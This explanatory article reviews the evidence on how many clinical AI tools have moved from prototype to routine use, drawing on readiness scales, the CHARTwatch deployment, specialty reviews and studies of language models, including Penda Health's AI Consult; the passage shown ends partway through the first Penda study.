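# How far AI tools in healthcare have moved from research into routine use: what the evidence shows

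## The stages from prototype to routine use

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that learns patterns from records, images or text and uses them to estimate a patient's risk, read a scan or draft a document. Researchers have built such tools for many branches of medicine, but they disagree about how many have reached patients, and their figures can look far apart. Only about 2% of studies of AI for intensive care took a tool into a working clinic (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, 2025). In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which gives a patient a risk score or class using statistical methods or machine learning (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez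 and colleagues could link only 0.2% of the AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to a test on outcomes such as death or readmission (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

These figures can all be true at once, because some are shares of papers and others are shares of hospitals or devices. A tool also goes through many stages between early development and routine use.

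### A ward model from first data to switch-off

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads each ward patient's vital signs and blood tests every hour and warns staff when the patient is likely to die or need intensive care. This example is hypothetical, but most of the problems described below are real. Many come from CHARTwatch, a similar warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history.

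The team begins with several years of past records in which the outcome is already known. It trains the model on some of them and checks it on the rest, a step called internal validation. This shows whether the data hold any useful signal and also reveals errors, such as a body temperature of 700 °C in the Toronto records. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. At this stage the model is a prototype, a working system that has been run only on past or simulated data and has not affected anyone's care.

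A good internal result does not show whether the model has learned signs of illness or the habits of one hospital. One of CHARTwatch's inputs, for example, is whether staff have measured a given blood value in the last six hours, which depends partly on when local doctors like to order tests. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. If the AUC falls sharply at a second hospital, the team has found a weakness that it could not have detected by reshuffling its own records.

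Those are still old records, though, complete and tidied after the event. In a silent evaluation, the model runs on live patient data while staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that read ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-back past images its AUC was 0.90. On new patients it was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. CHARTwatch also had data problems during its silent period. The hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart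 damage, so the team had to rescale the values. The database links that supplied medication data and nurses' notes proved unreliable, so the team dropped both inputs.

Some silent evaluations are less thorough. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on an international review that found that teams run them in very different ways, and that some publications give no detail on how the model performed in the clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent evaluations exist yet.

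Staff don't receive alerts during a silent evaluation, so it can't show how they will respond to them. For that the team needs a pilot, which is limited use in a real clinic, for a set time or group, to see whether the tool works there. A pilot shows whether alerts reach the right phones and whether the people who receive them find them useful. CHARTwatch went live in August 2020 for two of the hospital's seven general-medicine teams and reached the other teams, the nurses and the palliative care service over about six weeks.

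A pilot will not show whether patients do better, because it covers few patients and usually has no comparison group. A trial provides one. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* sets out a trial of another deterioration warning system. The trial randomises groups of patients rather than individuals, and measures deaths in hospital, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care, length of stay and readmissions. The Toronto group did not randomise. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the researchers measured how outcomes changed after the alerts began, using 13,649 general-medicine admissions, and compared this with the change across 8,470 admissions to wards without alerts. The method assumes that outcomes on both sets of wards would have changed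 in the same way without the alerts. That is a strong assumption here, because the general-medicine ward had just become the hospital's main ward for COVID-19 patients.

Routine use, or production deployment, is continuing use in ordinary care, outside any study. At this stage the model has to keep working despite staff turnover, software updates and the departure of its early supporters. CHARTwatch held up fairly well over its first 19 months, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.79 in the silent period, but its alerts were less reliable than planned. The team had set the threshold so that 40% of alerted patients would go on to deteriorate (on a broad definition that included a move to palliative care), but the share was 31% in the silent period and 27% in real use. Clinicians had asked for two false alerts to each true one, and they were getting nearly three.

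Continued monitoring picks up problems that a single evaluation cannot, such as slow drift in the patients or the data and a growing burden of alerts. It can also expose feedback loops. If nurses act on a warning and the patient recovers, the model's correct prediction can look like a false alarm in the data. In Toronto, staff reported that a handful of patients were setting off a very large number of alerts, so from March 2022 the system stopped sending alerts for a patient after the fifth. Published accounts of this kind of work are scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage and found 18, not all of which dealt with tools in live use.

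The last stage is withdrawal, when the hospital switches the model off or the maker pulls it. Removing the alerts shows how the ward copes without them once staff have come to expect them, which monitoring cannot show while the alerts are still running. Recalls give a rough idea of how often things go wrong on the market. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. A recall can end in a repair, so the share permanently withdrawn is probably lower.

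### The scales reviewers use

To describe how far a whole field has come, reviewers need to turn this history into a score. The most common tool is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that NASA devised for space technology. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* traces its move into medicine, including a version for intensive care by Fleuren and colleagues. In that version, level 1 is identifying a problem and level 2 is proposing a solution. Levels 3 and 4 are prototyping and development, 5 is validation, 6 is real-time testing, 7 is integration into the workflow, 8 is clinical testing and 9 is integration in clinical practice. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) defines two of these levels more precisely. At level 6, staff do not see the results, and level 9 requires an outcome evaluation of a model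 in routine practice, not in a clinical study.

Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) devised a six-stage scale in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*. The stages are T0 (development only), T1 (external or temporal validation), T2 (release of a usable tool, such as a web calculator), T3 (prospective clinical evaluation), T4 (a study of impact or implementation) and T5 (regulatory clearance or documented routine deployment).

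The simplest scheme sorts systems into prototypes, pilots and clinically deployed systems. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used it in *Application of knowledge graphs in health management for chronic disease patients*. To count as deployed, a system had to be in sustained operation as part of the routine workflow, with systematic monitoring of real-world outcomes.

| Stage of the ward model | Readiness level (intensive care) | Neurosurgery ladder | Three-box scheme |
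|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proposed solution | 1–2 | none | none |
| Development, internal validation | 3–4 | T0 | Prototype |
| External validation | 5 | T1 | Prototype |
| Release of a web calculator | none | T2 | Prototype, unless users test it |
| Silent evaluation | 6 | Unclear, perhaps T3 | Unclear |
| Pilot | 7 | T3 or T4 | Pilot |
| Trial of effect on patients | 8 | T4 | Pilot, however large |
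| Regulatory authorisation | none | T5 | none |
| Routine use | 9 | T5 | Deployed, if monitored |
| Withdrawal | none | none | none |

The three scales mostly agree on the early stages but differ on the later ones. The neurosurgery scale gives a cleared device that no hospital has ever used the same T5 rating as one in daily use. The review that uses it also describes 4.9% of its studies as being at the stage of clinical use, but that figure includes everything from T2 up, so it consists mostly of released calculators and apps. The three-category scheme is too strict, because a tool that thousands of nurses rely on would not count as deployed if nobody tracked its results. None of the three scales has a category for tools that entered clinical use and were later dropped.

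Papers can use the same readiness scale but interpret its levels differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* also uses nine levels, but its level 6 is a prospective pilot, which the intensive-care reviews would put at level 7. The gap is larger between *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU*, which places most published AI for children's intensive care at level 7, close to implementation, and van de Sande and colleagues, who put 89% of adult intensive-care studies at level 4 or below. The two groups probably read the scale differently, because children's units are unlikely to have been so far ahead, and the paediatric article adds that few if any of the systems had been used in a real unit for long.

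### How a review assigns a stage

Berkhout and colleagues searched five databases for papers from July 2020 to June 2024, using terms for intensive care, AI and decision support, and found 17,401 records. Two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 2,239 papers to read in full. Of these, 1,263 met the criteria, which included original research, adult patients, and a model built on intensive-care data for use in intensive care. The reviewers recorded each paper's aim, country, type and size of dataset, and kind of AI on a standard form, and assigned the study a readiness level.

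In the 2021 review, one author screened all the titles and abstracts. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* used a text classifier instead of human readers for this step, and it classified 510 of 6,188 papers as describing mature models.

Whoever does the coding assigns the code to a paper. The code records what one team had done by the time it wrote that article, and the form has no question about what happened to the model afterwards. The code can therefore differ greatly from the product's actual stage, as CHARTwatch shows. Its makers described the choice of model in one article and the deployment in another, and the comparison of patient outcomes came later. A reviewer using the intensive-care scale might give these articles a 4, a 7 or 9, and an 8, respectively, though all three cover the same software. If a hospital turns on a vendor's model and publishes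 nothing, that use gets no code.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists eye-imaging products by name and gives the highest level of published evidence for each. LumineticsCore, known in Europe as IDx-DR, has been tested in a randomised trial, while the search found no evidence for DeepDee.

### Papers, models, devices and hospitals

There are at least four things to count (papers, models, authorised devices and hospitals), and the number of one can't be worked out from the number of another. Nearly half of the neurosurgery papers compared two or more models, so the number of papers doesn't give the number of models. If a company that sells electronic health records (EHRs, the software in which a hospital keeps patient records) took over the invented ward model and shipped it to 500 hospitals, the number of hospitals using AI could rise by 500 and the number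 of models by one, while the number of papers stayed the same. In the US hospital survey, a hospital counts as a user even if its only model predicts missed appointments.

Authorisation, purchase and use are also three separate events, and any of them can happen without the others. Authorisation is permission to sell. Most AI devices in the US have it through 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market; the maker need not run a prospective test of whether it helps patients. Lee and Youn (2026) put the limit of this in four words: "authorization is not adoption." Payment records point the same way. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, cite an analysis of US insurance claims from 2023 that found only 16 medical AI procedures with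 billing codes, at a time when the FDA had authorised hundreds of devices. (A hospital can of course use a device without billing for it separately, so 16 is no measure of use either.)

The purchase stage can be hard to identify. Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, 80% have models from the company that makes their health record software, so the AI may come with a system they already pay for. Half use models they developed themselves, which can go into service without being sold, as CHARTwatch did.

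Use begins when staff see the output and can act on it. CHARTwatch ran on live data from November 2019, but no doctor received an alert until August 2020. A survey that counted every hospital with such a system running could have included this one months too early. Use was still partial after the alerts began. The hospital's protocol called for checking vital signs every four hours after an alert, and staff did this for about 65% of alerts in the first few months and about 74% by the winter of 2021–22.

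## The view that most clinical AI never leaves research

The fullest case for this view comes from a group at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, whose members have twice reviewed the published research on AI for adult intensive care. AI looks promising there because a doctor treating a patient on a ventilator may have to consider more than two hundred variables, which software can follow hour after hour but no person can. The group objects that researchers keep building models from old records and hardly ever try them on current patients. In the latest review, Berkhout and colleagues call for a "paradigm shift" from retrospective validation, which checks a model against past records, to prospective testing, which runs it on new patients as they arrive. They also want researchers to test complete systems as well as the models inside them.

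### Two counts of intensive-care research

van de Sande and colleagues covered the literature from July 1991 to July 2020, and Berkhout and colleagues carried the search on to June 2024. Both teams coded studies on the nine-level readiness scale and judged their risk of bias, meaning how likely a study's methods are to have distorted its result.

| | To July 2020 | July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
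| Studies | 494 | 1,263 |
| Level 4 or below (development) | 441 (89.3%) | 936 (74%) |
| Level 5 (external validation) | 35 (7.1%) | 302 (24%) |
| Level 6 (live data, staff see nothing) | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Level 7 (feasibility in the workflow) | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| Level 8 (clinical testing) | 10 (2%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| Level 9 (outcomes in routine practice) | 0 | 0 |
| High risk of bias | 81% | 53% |
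| Unclear risk of bias | 7% | 37% |
| Low risk of bias | 12% | 11% |

The bias figures cover only studies that developed a model, 467 in the first period and 1,103 in the second.

Researchers produced two and a half times as many studies in four years as in the previous 29. The clearest change is the growth of external validation, with 34% of studies in 2024 testing a finished model on outside patients, up from 14% in 2020. Studies with external validation were also somewhat better made. Of these, 17% had a low risk of bias, compared with 9% of those that stopped at an earlier level.

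The share of studies that reached the next step, use in a working unit, hardly changed. Studies at level 6 or above rose from 1% of the total in 2020 to 3% in 2024, but 3% would be only about eleven studies in a year with as many papers as 2023. From one full period to the next, the share fell from 18 of 494 studies (3.6%) to 25 of 1,263 (2%). This is partly because clinical trials came early in this field. The ten trials that van de Sande and colleagues found all date from 1997 to 2017. They found none from the next two and a half years, although the number of papers on model development tripled from 30 in 2017 to 92 in 2019. They call this growth "mainly horizontal", meaning that on a chart of readiness by year, the studies spread to the right without climbing.

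The fall in the share of studies at high risk of bias is less encouraging than it looks, because the share at low risk did not rise and most of the fall reflects more studies being rated "unclear". For more than a third of the newer studies, the reviewers could not tell whether the methods were sound because the papers left out necessary information. Only 16% of the newer papers cited a reporting standard, a checklist of what such a paper should contain, though that share rose from 14% in 2021 to 23% in 2024.

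Newer kinds of AI had got no further by mid-2024. None of the 30 studies of generative AI or the 40 of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, had reached a clinical setting. (Outside intensive care, Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Digital Scribes*, found no fully deployed tool among 16 studies of software that drafts notes from consultations.)

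The pattern is much the same in intensive care for newborns and children. *From bytes to bedside* (2024) covers 262 studies, most of which were still at the prototype or development stage and none of which put a model into routine practice. The paper rates 77% of the studies at high risk of bias, usually because they had too few patients.

The adult count misses some relevant work because Berkhout and colleagues left out models designed for use beyond intensive care. They note that this excluded a randomised trial in which a model based on nurses' records lowered hospital patients' risk of deterioration.

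### Other specialties

AI research in neurosurgery also rarely reaches routine use, which suggests that intensive care is not a special case, despite its unusually sick patients and complicated routines. Ghimire and colleagues reviewed 1,063 studies, published from 2015 to 2026, that used AI to predict something about neurosurgical patients, such as a tumour's type or the chance of complications. In 679 (64%), researchers developed a model and went no further, and in 332 (31%) they also tested it on patients from another place or time. Another 34 studies released something a surgeon could use, such as a web calculator, and 15 evaluated the model prospectively in a clinic. Three reported regulatory clearance or routine use, and none examined the effect of putting a model into practice.

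Excluding the 34 released tools, which may have no users, leaves 18 studies (1.7%), close to the 2% in intensive care.

The quality of the neurosurgery studies is worse. Ghimire and colleagues rated 962 of them at high risk of bias and the other 101 as unclear. The main problems were in the analysis. For example, only 385 studies (36%) had an identifiable result for calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well by risk and still give every one of them a risk that is far too high, which matters a great deal to a patient deciding whether to have brain surgery.

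Reported accuracy is high, with a pooled AUC of 0.86 across the 451 studies that reported one. Because there are so many studies, that average is precise (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.86), but it is a poor guide to any one model. The 95% prediction interval, the range likely to contain the AUC in a new setting, runs from 0.68 to 0.94. A hospital can't tell from the average where in this range a given model would fall on its own patients, which is a good argument for the prospective testing that the Erasmus group wants.

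Ghimire and colleagues go further and treat the published AUCs as optimistic upper limits. Their evidence for this is mixed. Very few studies report an AUC below 0.70, which may be because weak results go unpublished, although they note that other explanations are possible. But the pooled AUC stayed at 0.86 when they kept only the 241 studies that tested their models on patients from another place or period, and again when they excluded studies at high risk of bias.

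Research on chronic kidney disease is even further from clinical use. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found no evidence of deployment in 159 of 169 studies. Nine presented a prototype, an app or a similar tool, and one retrospectively examined a model in operational use. None prospectively measured a model's effect on patients. The reviewers searched only Scopus, so they may have missed some deployed tools, but only a large number of missing studies would change the overall finding.

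Many of these models offered doctors little. In 122 of the 169 studies, the software detected kidney disease that was already present, in many cases from the same blood tests that doctors use to diagnose it. Several reported accuracy close to 100%, which is less impressive when the inputs largely contain the diagnosis. Only 46 studies clearly tried to predict a future event, such as kidney failure or the start of dialysis. These studies were better tested, with 16 of the 46 externally validated, compared with 21 of the full 169. The AUC of one of these models fell from 0.93 on internal data to 0.85 on external data.

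Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and some other movement disorders through electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. Researchers have tried AI for choosing the right patients, placing the electrodes precisely and then adjusting the current. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026) placed 86.2% of 239 studies at levels 2 to 4 of the readiness scale and 13.8% at levels 5 and 6, with none reaching level 7.

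The studies were often very small, and those with human subjects had a median of 20 patients. In 63 of the 239 studies, the model had more input variables than examples to learn from, so it could easily fit the noise in its data. Only 14 studies used external validation. Souei and colleagues conclude that weak validation holds the field back more than weak algorithms do, and Ghimire and colleagues say much the same of neurosurgery: "The bottleneck is no longer algorithmic." Neither team works with the Erasmus group's patients or papers, so their conclusions are useful support for its diagnosis.

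Xu and colleagues looked at a different technology, the knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as a network of linked items (a disease, its symptoms, the drugs that treat it). They found 15 studies that used one to help people manage chronic disease. Twelve described prototypes, three described pilots, and none described a system in clinical deployment. In one pilot, people tried a tool for managing epilepsy and rated how easy it was to use. In another, a system's treatment advice for stomach cancer agreed with the hospital's specialist team more than 90% of the time. Seven of the 15 studies gave no measure of performance. Finding no deployed systems is weak evidence by itself, because even if one such system in ten were in routine use, a sample of 15 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

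### Reviews with higher rates

Some reviews report more clinical use. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, the closest comparison with intensive care, applies the same nine-level scale to software that takes a patient's medical history or decides how urgently the patient needs care. Six of its 86 studies (7%) were at level 6 or above, and two of those were at level 9, which no study in either adult intensive-care review reached. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, which sorted papers automatically, reports a similar share across all of medicine, about 8%. That figure includes models with regulatory approval as well as those in active use, so the share in use is probably lower.

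*Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care* (Iannone, Kaur and Johnson, 2025) covers 61 studies published between January 2019 and November 2024, of which six (10%) described tools in clinical use. Five of those six involved generative AI, and the other was a system for diagnosing COVID-19 pneumonia. Of the remaining studies, six were about ideas only, 26 about development and 15 about validation. Three were trial protocols and five were trials, on subjects such as screening for diabetic eye disease and automated insulin delivery.

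This result is awkward for the Erasmus group, because nearly all of the use comes from a kind of tool that had not reached the bedside in the group's own field. The number of papers is small, but it may be an undercount, because Iannone and colleagues did not include companies' own research. They point out that companies are quickly putting commercial tools into practices without academic validation.

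The highest rates come from reviews that searched specifically for tools in use. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, included implementation terms in their search and started with 194 records, compared with 17,401 for Berkhout and colleagues. Of the 18 studies with enough information about implementation, three (17%) described a system in live operation, and another 12 described one still in development or at the pilot stage. Because the search targeted implementation, the 17% is a poor estimate for emergency medicine as a whole. It is more informative that two-thirds of the studies described systems that had got no further than a pilot, even though the papers were chosen because they dealt with implementation.

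*Artificial Intelligence–Driven Tools in Mental Health Service Delivery* reviewed 26 studies. Half reported use in real-world practice, half were pilots, and none were prototypes. The review can show how tools that reached a mental health service divide between pilots and real-world use, but not how many tools never reached one.

Even a generous definition of use can produce a low rate. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* counts a tool as clinically deployed if its output is available during real care and could inform what staff do. Only 12 studies (2.5%) met this definition, and most of these were pilots or trials within a routine service. The 12 included studies of eye-screening programmes in which the AI result led directly to a referral, and of systems that help doctors recognise abnormalities during a colonoscopy.

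In the reviews that covered studies from every stage, the share that reached a working clinic is mostly between 2% and 10%. The share depends on the field and on how the reviewers defined their categories, but development and validation studies make up the great majority in all of these reviews.

### Missed benefit and wasted effort

Berkhout and colleagues conclude that the gap between development and use represents "missed opportunities for improved patient care" and an inefficient use of resources.

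The first conclusion holds only if the unused models would have helped. The group's most direct evidence is the ten trials in the 2021 review, seven of which reported a significant improvement. In one, a randomised trial of 380 patients, a model predicted when patients could come off the ventilator, and those in the AI group spent about five fewer days on it. In another randomised trial, of a sepsis warning system called InSight, patients had shorter stays and fewer died.

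These trials are weak evidence. The InSight trial had 142 patients, which was also the median for all clinical studies. One of the ten trials had three patients. Two others measured how complete doctors' lists of patients' problems were, which may not have made any difference to the patients. A second InSight study, with 1,328 patients, reported 60% fewer sepsis-related deaths in hospital, but it was not randomised, and an effect of that size from a warning system is hard to believe.

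*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares AI with human practitioners across 171 studies of models that reached the clinic. The AI was right 81.7% of the time and the practitioners 77.8%. The advantage disappeared when researchers used a model in a different city or country from where it was developed (74.1% for the AI and 76.3% for practitioners, a difference that could easily be due to chance). A hospital that passed over a model from elsewhere may therefore have missed very little. Even a more accurate model may not benefit patients, since a correct answer helps a patient only if it changes the treatment.

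The Erasmus researchers rated the studies behind about nine in ten of the newer intensive-care models as being at high or unclear risk of bias. This is a further problem for their argument, because patients lose nothing when a hospital declines to use a model that doesn't work. The researchers can fairly reply that they are asking for better testing, not for hospitals to adopt existing models. The missed benefit would then come from the good models that proper testing would have identified, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

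There is stronger evidence that researchers waste effort by constantly building new models, often from the same data, while rarely testing existing ones. Of the 1,215 newer intensive-care studies that developed a model, 562 (46%) used versions of the same public database, MIMIC. Sixty of the 169 kidney studies used a single public file of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. Of the 1,063 neurosurgery studies, only two were designed solely to test an existing model.

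The reviews include no estimate of what this costs. A paper that compares algorithms on a free dataset may take little more than a student's time, and the student may learn something from it. Many of the sixty papers on those 400 cases were probably never meant to be products, so it would be odd to count them all as products that failed to reach patients.

These reviews also have a more basic limit. The claim that most clinical AI never leaves research is about what eventually happens to each model, and Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow individual models from one level to the next. As with CHARTwatch, a model's early papers keep their low codes after the model has advanced. Van de Sande and colleagues report that InSight went from prototype to validation and then to clinical testing.

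To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share of a fixed group of projects later reached routine use. They could start with the 58 intensive-care studies that reported external validation in 2021 and ask each team whether its model is now in routine use.

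## Language-model studies and clinical use

Most of the models in the intensive-care and neurosurgery reviews had a single purpose, and a team had to build each one from patient records. By contrast, a company trains a large language model on a vast body of text, and it can then produce text in reply to almost any instruction, including a request to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a diagnosis. Such models might reach clinics faster than earlier clinical AI because nobody has to build a new one for each task. The evidence so far is mixed. None of the 30 generative-AI studies in the intensive-care review had reached a clinical setting, but most of the tools in use in the primary-care review were generative.

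### Medical text before generative AI

Software for analysing medical text existed long before ChatGPT, but it was rarely used in patient care. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 studies from January 2014 to March 2024 that used software to analyse clinicians' notes on cancer. In 224 of them, the system was a proof of concept that had run only in a research setting. One team piloted its system in a clinic, and another reported which specialties used a system that had just entered clinical use, and for what purposes. None of the 226 studies measured a system's effect on patient care.

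These teams had to do a lot of work before they could pilot anything. They built a new model or retrained an old one in 179 studies, and they relied on hand-labelled notes in 181. This probably explains why the datasets were small, with a median of 838 documents for training. Only 21 studies tested the system on notes from elsewhere. Some of the tools may still have been useful, since 25 studies compared a system with current practice and reported benefits such as faster extraction of information.

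Only two of the 226 studies used large language models, so the review gives a fair picture of the field before they arrived.

### Counts of language-model studies

Research on language models has grown far faster than testing of these models on patients. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, cite a systematic review by Chen and colleagues that found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those (0.4% of all the studies) were prospective randomised trials.

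The number of studies that took place in a working clinic is below 1,048 and probably above 19. The higher figure counts all studies that used real patient data, including those that only ran a model on old discharge letters. The lower figure counts only randomised studies, but a hospital can try out a tool, or use it every day, without randomising anyone.

The use of real data seems to be growing. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that only 5% of the 519 studies in an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues tested a model on data from real patient care. The two teams may have defined real data differently, but a rise from 5% to 23% is large enough that some of it is probably genuine.

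Trials are also becoming more common, from a very low base. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models in medicine*, found 27 trials, only five of which had published results. Mourão and Juliasse describe a more recent trial of a chatbot that helps people move from primary care to a specialist. Researchers randomised 2,069 patients at two health centres. The average specialist consultation fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1, and patients reported that communication was easier.

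Reviews of single fields come closer to measuring clinical use. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 187 eye-care studies up to November 2024, four of which (2.1%) assessed a language model in a real clinic. The share in adult intensive care is almost the same.

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, surveyed 46 papers on language software for emergency departments and found no report of such software being deployed there. Twenty-four papers relied on past records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and only one study collected data during live care. The system closest to deployment runs on an online consultation platform. The lack of reported deployments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Srirag and colleagues class 19 of the papers as only adjacent to emergency care, and some of the 46 predate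 large language models.

For *Large language models in healthcare*, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) searched the literature up to April 2026 and found a higher share of studies in real clinical settings. Of their 78 studies, 52 used benchmarks or past records, 17 simulated a clinical workflow, and nine took place in real clinical settings. Nine in 78 is a poor estimate of the deployment rate, however, because they also included systematic analyses and conceptual frameworks, which have nothing to deploy, and kept only 78 studies from a literature in which Chen and colleagues counted thousands.

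| Subject of the review | Studies | In a real clinical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer notes, mostly before language models | 226 | 2 (0.9%) |
| Language models in eye care | 187 | 4 (2.1%) |
| Language software for emergency departments | 46 | 0 |
| Language models across healthcare | 78 | 9 (11.5%) |
| All AI in primary care | 61 | 11 (18%) |

The primary-care figure combines six tools in use with five trials.

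### The exception in primary care

Iannone and colleagues found one non-generative tool in use, for diagnosing COVID-19 pneumonia. Its paper's title places it in an emergency department, a setting the review was meant to exclude. If it is excluded, all five primary-care tools in use were generative.

Counting only language-model papers sharpens the contrast with other kinds of AI. Judging by their titles, at least four more of the 61 studies concerned language models. Three were at the validation stage and one discussed ideas. Five of about nine language-model studies therefore covered tools in use, compared with one of about 52 studies of other AI. These numbers are very small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

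Four of the five tools drafted notes from the audio of consultations, and the fifth drafted replies to patients' messages. Iannone and colleagues class all five as cognitive support for doctors, which makes them sound closer to medical judgement than they are, since none advised on a diagnosis or treatment. Language models have therefore broken the old pattern in paperwork, where a doctor can correct a draft before it does any harm, but the review contains no evidence that they have broken it in clinical decisions.

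### Why a language-model study may be an exam

A clinic that uses a general model can skip most of the development stage because the company that sells the model has already trained it. Instead of collecting and labelling thousands of records, the clinic writes a prompt, a set of instructions that may include background information and a few examples of good answers. The clinic still has to decide which parts of the record the model receives, when its output appears and who checks it, but that work belongs to the later stages of the readiness scale.

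In the cancer-notes review, 79% of studies built or retrained a model. In the eye-care review, 165 of the 187 studies (88%) tested a model as the company supplied it, sometimes by typing questions into ChatGPT's website.

Many of these studies test how well a model answers questions, as when a team gives ChatGPT an eye surgeon's board exam. They don't produce a tool that a hospital could install. Zhang and colleagues found 41 studies that used standardised examinations and 86 that put general medical queries to a model. At least half of the 187 studies involved no real patient's case.

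The low rates therefore mean different things in intensive care and eye care. Many of the 98% of intensive-care studies that stopped short of the clinic produced a model that somebody could have taken further. A study that tests an existing chatbot on exam questions produces no such model, and doctors may already be using that chatbot. So the 2% in eye care is a poor measure of failed projects, though it is good evidence that few researchers have tested these models in practice.

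Exam results are also a weak guide to how well a model will work in practice. Bang, who reviewed medical benchmarks, notes that language models now routinely beat people on licensing exams, but that little is known about how this carries over to clinical work. In a randomised study that Mourão and Juliasse cite, models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of 1,800 tests. When members of the public used the same models, they identified a correct condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses, which was no better than people who could use any source of help they liked.

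That study involved the public, and clinicians would probably do better. But test results can overstate how well a model would perform in a hospital too. Researchers studying triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, usually give the model notes completed later in the visit. Srirag and colleagues point out that these notes include information the triage nurse would not yet have, which inflates the model's accuracy.

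Scores from different exams are also hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 tests of diagnosis in eye care and got an average accuracy of 59%, but the results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 had a higher pooled score than its successor, GPT-4, most likely because the two models answered different questions.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

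Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has gone further than most in testing a language model that comments on clinical decisions. Its clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built a tool called AI Consult to catch the officers' mistakes.

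Penda already had software that gave reminders based on fixed rules. Together with other quality work, it had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but it covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a language model, which gave feedback when an officer pressed a button. The quality team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. However, officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

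The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medication, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The prompt adds information about Penda, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of suitable responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow marks a warning that the officer can choose to open, and red produces a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer always makes the final decision.

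Penda did not retrain the model, and most of its difficulties were with timing and thresholds. The team first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early design, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check, which could produce another alert, and so on. The model also gave red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda had to make the threshold more lenient. A hospital with its own prediction model would face similar problems in a pilot, but would have to build the model first.

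#### The first study

Penda gave the second version to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the notes for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error. The physicians evidently applied a strict standard, but the clinicians still had plenty of room to improve.

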